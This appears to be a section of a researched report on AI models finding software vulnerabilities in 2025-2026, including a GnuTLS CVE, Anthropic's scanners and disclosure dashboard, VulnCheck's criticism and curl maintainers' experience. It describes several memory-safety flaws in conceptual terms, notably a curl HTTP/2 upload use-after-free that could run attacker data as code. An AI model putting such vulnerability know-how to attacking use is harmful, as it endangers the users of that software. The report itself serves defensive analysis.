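GnuTLS is a library that programs use to make encrypted connections. To prove its identity, a website presents a certificate, a small file that links the site's name to its encryption key. A certificate authority signs this file. Because an authority might issue a certificate to an impostor, public logs list certificates so that a site's real owner can look for ones that shouldn't exist. A log returns a signed timestamp as a receipt, which the authority can put inside the certificate.

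The part of the certificate that holds these timestamps includes a number giving its length. In CVE-2025-32989, GnuTLS could accept that number when it was wrong. If the length is given as 300 bytes but there are only 100 bytes of timestamps, the library may read another 200 bytes of whatever the program has stored next in memory.

The caption flaw lets an attacker overwrite memory, while this one only makes the program read it, so it gives an attacker no direct way to insert instructions. But the program may crash if it reads memory it isn't allowed to access. Ubuntu's *USN-7635-1* warned that a remote attacker could cause such a crash or possibly obtain sensitive information. GnuTLS rated the flaw medium severity.

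According to the GnuTLS announcement, Google's fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz "spotted" the flaw and OpenAI reported it. It isn't clear whether OpenAI found it separately or started from the fuzzer's result. Turning a crash into a report that a maintainer can act on is useful work, but a smaller achievement than finding a flaw that existing tools missed.

OpenAI handled the disclosure carefully. In OpenAI's *[Security] Vulnerability in GnuTLS SCT extension parsing*, its researchers wrote that they had validated the behaviour, attached a detailed report and offered to help check the patch. They did not plan to publish without an agreement unless the risk required it. They suggested a medium severity, and GnuTLS agreed. They also suggested medium for the flaw that made GnuTLS free memory twice, but the project rated it low. OpenAI's higher rating is a small example of the exaggerated severity that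 it later claimed to have cut by 90%.

An outside developer, Andrew Hamilton, wrote the fix, and GnuTLS released it in version 3.8.10 in July 2025. The project said that a common compiler setting, which adds checks on memory operations, would effectively prevent the problem. Linux distributors then had to update their own copies. *CVE-2025-32989*, an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, links to Red Hat update notices from 2025 and 2026.

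### Anthropic's scanner

In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had "found and validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities" in open-source projects. That total is much larger than OpenAI's list, but the two are not comparable. Anthropic counted flaws that it had validated, whereas someone outside the company has also accepted a flaw that has a CVE number and a maintainer's advisory. Anthropic's total also doesn't show how many candidate findings the company discarded, or how many of the flaws had a fix that users could install.

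When a reader mentioned the claim under AISLE's post, AISLE welcomed the result but said finding some bugs was not the hardest part. It considered it more important to find difficult flaws in heavily audited code, earn maintainers' trust and get patches accepted. AISLE sells a competing system and had just done well on those measures, but curl's experience in 2025 supports its point about trust.

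Claude Code Security followed later in February. It scanned whole codebases, while the August 2025 review tool checked only the files changed in a pull request. In April, Anthropic opened a public beta under the name Claude Security, and in August it added scans with Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models.

Both companies' products look for flaws by reasoning about the code, check the results and suggest patches for a person to approve. In describing the checks, Anthropic emphasized that Claude re-examines each finding and tries to disprove it, while OpenAI emphasized running the code in a sandbox. Re-examination can work on a program that is hard to run, but the model may repeat the mistake that produced the false alarm. A crash or a successful login is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

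### Who can use the tools

Because attackers could use the same tools, both companies restrict access to some of them. Anthropic went furthest in April, when it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, citing a large increase in the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software first.

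In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. These safeguards can hinder honest security work, because a defender testing a flaw and a criminal preparing an attack may ask for the same thing. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to have their work approved. The arrangement was similar in December. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

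At the end of July, OpenAI released the code for part of its product, a command-line tool that scans a repository, tracks findings and checks changes before developers accept them. The licence allows anyone to read and modify this code. *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the scanner behind the tool remained a limited beta for approved customers. A maintainer could therefore inspect how the tool handled a project's files, but couldn't run a scan without OpenAI's permission. *How to scan your code with the Codex Security CLI* (Copes), a developer's guide available in September, still told readers they needed access.

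These restrictions may delay less capable attackers, who would otherwise get a ready-made scanner. They do little to stop a group that can build its own, as AISLE did. They can also exclude the volunteers who maintain widely used software, unless the companies make an exception. OpenAI made one in March with Codex for OSS, a programme offering maintainers free ChatGPT accounts, code review and Codex Security. It began with a small group, and the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, were already using the scanner to find and patch flaws.

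Maintainers of public projects also need to be careful about where results appear. OpenAI warns in *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak*, a guide to its wider set of security products, that findings posted on a pull request are as visible as the request itself. On a public project, anyone can read them. That does little harm if the flaw exists only in the proposed change, but a comment that reveals an older flaw would bypass coordinated disclosure.

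Early accounts from users were mixed. The developer muraco-ai scanned a home-made Slack bot and liked how easily a finding led to a proposed fix, though one small program is a poor test of accuracy. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source*, relayed OpenAI's warning that repeated scans of the same code can give different results. A single clean scan is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe, and a cautious team may want to run several. In a second guide, on adding the tool to automated checks, Vaughan warned that its costs surprise people.

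## April to December 2026: outsiders check the results

Outsiders could check OpenAI's sixteen CVE numbers one at a time. Anthropic had thousands of findings, and most had to stay secret until a fix arrived or a deadline passed. In May 2026, the company opened a public dashboard that counts its findings at each stage. It updated the dashboard on 2 November with figures for the previous twelve months (Anthropic, 2026).

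### From 37,966 candidates to 629 fixes

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate findings from Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Total reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

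Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate finding as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude found and no one has yet checked. Six outside firms engaged by Anthropic then try to reproduce the problem, judge whether it is real and how serious it is, and write a report for the maintainer.

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real. This is a generous measure of precision because it includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. A second report of the caption flaw in the photo library would count as a true positive, even though it wouldn't make anyone safer. Anthropic counts this way because the firms finish their work before the maintainer gives an opinion. It considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though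 a slow one.

The rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates. Anthropic gives priority to the candidates that look most serious, and those may be valid more often than the rest. The rate also doesn't cover 63% of the reports that maintainers received, because Anthropic sent those without the firms' review.

Checking and reporting are both slow. In October, Anthropic said the firms had reviewed about 6,000 findings in the previous six months, or 1,000 a month. At that pace, they would need more than two and a half years to check the existing candidates, even if Claude produced no more. By November, the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reviewed reports. Duplicates may explain part of the gap, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is holding many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity to report them.

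Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, twice the share in May, when *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches. Many of the later reports were too recent for maintainers to have had a fair chance to fix them. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have been open more than five months later, well past the usual 90 days. The share still open could be somewhat lower, because Anthropic later found many duplicates among its reports and may not know of every fix.

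### VulnCheck's criticism

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has tracked Anthropic's results since April. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity wrote that the record looked like "a staggering failure". Garrity had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026, and knew of attacks using only two of them. Garrity counted 217 fixes for the 37,966 findings, only 15 more fixes than in September.

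The count of 217 fixes is almost certainly too low. It comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list with an entry for each finding the company has reported or plans to report. The dashboard's 629 covers every reported flaw that Anthropic knows a maintainer has fixed. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and holds back details for several weeks after a patch, which probably explains part of the difference. Over roughly the same two months, the ledger gained 15 fixes while the dashboard's count rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Garrity's list of 442 CVEs also suggests more than 217 fixes, since projects usually publish a CVE along with a fix.

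Anthropic's record-keeping still deserves criticism. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's separate list of CVEs had 70 entries while the main ledger had 82. The company does publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each finding so outsiders can later confirm that nobody has altered the details. But a hash doesn't show that a finding is correct or help anyone reconcile the totals.

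Dividing fixes by all candidates also understates how well maintainers are doing. Even with the higher count of 629, only 1.7% of candidates have led to a fix, but some candidates aren't flaws, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported. The 12% figure is a better guide to how maintainers are coping, while the 1.7% is a reasonable measure of how far Claude's searching is ahead of all the work that follows.

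The number of duplicates on the ledger jumped from 2 to 1,670, which suggests poor sorting at Anthropic. Anthropic uses that label when two of its own findings are the same bug. If someone else already knew about a bug, Anthropic marks its finding as withdrawn. Garrity also cited the jump as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them, but had better evidence of rediscovery in September, when the ledger included 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

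The criticism of Claude's severity ratings is well supported. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it claimed "thousands" of further flaws at those levels. A count like that could shrink by almost half under the maintainers' ratings.

The small number of attacks is harder to interpret. One of the two exploited flaws was in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, and let a stranger read a site's database without logging in. Garrity took the low total as a sign that Anthropic's discoveries were of little use to attackers. It could also mean that maintainers patched the flaws and users updated before attackers learned of them. Some attacks also go unnoticed or come later. A fairer test would compare these 442 flaws with similar ones that people found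 by other means.

In a separate analysis, VulnCheck concluded that AI models appeared to have helped companies and researchers find and fix flaws they would probably have overlooked.

### Curl and OSS Scanner

Daniel Stenberg writes publicly about what happens to the reports curl receives. In May, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) described a scan of 178,000 lines of curl's code with Mythos Preview. The scan listed five vulnerabilities. Curl's maintainers confirmed one, of low severity, and judged three to be false positives and one to be an ordinary bug.

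Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suggested in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that earlier AI scanners had already found everything in curl that Mythos could have found. But Paganini reported in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (2026) that about six weeks later, curl fixed 18 more flaws in a single release, six of them found by AISLE. Mythos's short list was therefore poor evidence that curl was nearly free of flaws.

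In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends Claude's findings, without human review, to open-source projects that ask for them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it is often unsuitable for the maintainers who most need help.

*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an early check in which professional testers examined 97 findings from 48 projects, all rated high or critical. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but duplicates of known issues or other findings, and one wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling", but said Anthropic's were now as good as those from people and sometimes better. When a report included a working exploit, an engineer could verify it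 at once.

Curl joined at the end of October and received 45 vulnerability reports on 5 November. VulnCheck cited an early count of the 34 reports then public. Curl had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet judged nine. Stenberg gave the maintainers' initial verdict on all 45 in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

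The scanner had found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%) but a vulnerability in only five (11%). VulnCheck took the rejections as a reason to doubt Anthropic's 94.2% rate. The rejections are a good reason to doubt that 94.2% of the findings matter for security, but they don't show that the bugs weren't real. Curl had also become stricter about calling unlikely problems vulnerabilities. Claude had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so the batch is not comparable with the 97 serious findings that the testers checked.

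Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but much too long, and thought they labeled bugs as vulnerabilities too readily. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often people had to work out the fix themselves. Eleven of the bugs were still pending when Stenberg wrote. If later batches are as trivial, the curl project may reconsider taking part.

Luna Tong of Anthropic had also used OSS Scanner to find a much worse flaw in how curl handles uploads over HTTP/2, a common web protocol. A malicious server could reset the upload so that curl released a block of memory but kept a reference to it. While closing down, curl could then download the server's data into that memory and run it as code. Stenberg rated the flaw high severity and called it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. An attack needs an upload of about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's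 server and a particular arrangement of memory, so he thought most attempts would only cause a crash.

Stenberg reported that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. Its bounty programme had taken more than six years to bring in the same number. The worthless AI reports of 2025 had practically disappeared in the spring, and curl was now receiving hundreds of mostly accurate ones. Accurate reports take more work, because maintainers have to fix the bugs they describe. Stenberg called this a much harder problem and said all the key maintainers were overloaded.

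Since 26 October, curl has therefore asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. It still handles high and critical flaws in private. Public reporting gives up the secrecy of coordinated disclosure and gives attackers more time to exploit those flaws before the next release, but Stenberg saw no way to avoid that.

### A surge in serious CVEs

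Large software makers have had an easier time. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla's ratings are more convincing than Claude's own.

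Epoch AI looked for a wider effect by counting the high and critical CVEs from 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* reports about 1,500 in June, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Epoch AI (2026) later raised that old record from roughly 440 to 490, which would make June's count about three times as high.

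The surge coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI warned against attributing all of it to the model. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so companies were probably also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, a similar count covering twenty large vendors, Poleg found that the rise had begun by February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

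Companies with early access to Mythos were mostly enthusiastic. The security company Palo Alto Networks said the latest models helped it do a year's worth of penetration testing, or simulated attacks, in under three weeks. Anthropic reported that the company's next release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Mozilla considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. These companies chose what to publish about a model that few others could test, but a patch in a shipped product is better evidence than an unconfirmed finding.

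### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Companies like these provide the strongest evidence for the claim that AI favours defenders. They can scan code before releasing it, when most attackers can't see it, so the flaws they catch never reach users. They also have engineers to check the findings and test the patches. Under Project Glasswing, they could use Mythos Preview for this work before the public had a similar model.

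That head start may be short. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. AISLE claimed that even some small open models, which anyone can download, could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. Recognising a known flaw is easier than finding a new one in a large program, but attackers don't need the best model to find something useful. By comparison, nearly seven months after Project Glasswing began, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

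Attackers may also find the same flaws independently. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve. In response, its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the usual 90-day disclosure deadline to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for all others, for reports sent on or after 1 January 2027. Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch, down from 45.

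A shorter deadline leaves attackers less time to rediscover a flaw in secret, but it helps only if maintainers can meet it. Many are missing the current one. Anthropic says some of the serious flaws it reported more than 90 days ago are still undisclosed, and it is giving their maintainers another 30 days.

Anthropic will offer some relief by including a patch or workaround where possible, agreeing on a manageable pace before sending a project many findings, and negotiating longer deadlines for software that is hard to update. The new deadlines won't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. When OpenAI launched Aardvark, it said it preferred collaboration to rigid deadlines. That approach puts less pressure on volunteers, but also on slow suppliers.

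Even a published fix helps attackers for a while. Stenberg wrote that whenever curl announces new fixes, researchers immediately use AI to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the patches. Criminals can do the same, and they can attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, even if few users have installed it.

Maintainers therefore need more help after flaws are found. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) argues that AI companies are exposing flaws faster than anyone can triage them and must do more about it. Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies led by the software security firm Chainguard, aims to merge duplicate reports and send them to maintainers in batches. By late June it had processed more than 20,000 findings and written over 2,000 patches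 for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). The Linux Foundation has started a similar group, Akrites, with a shared team for responding to security problems. Maintainers still have to decide whether each patch is safe to accept.
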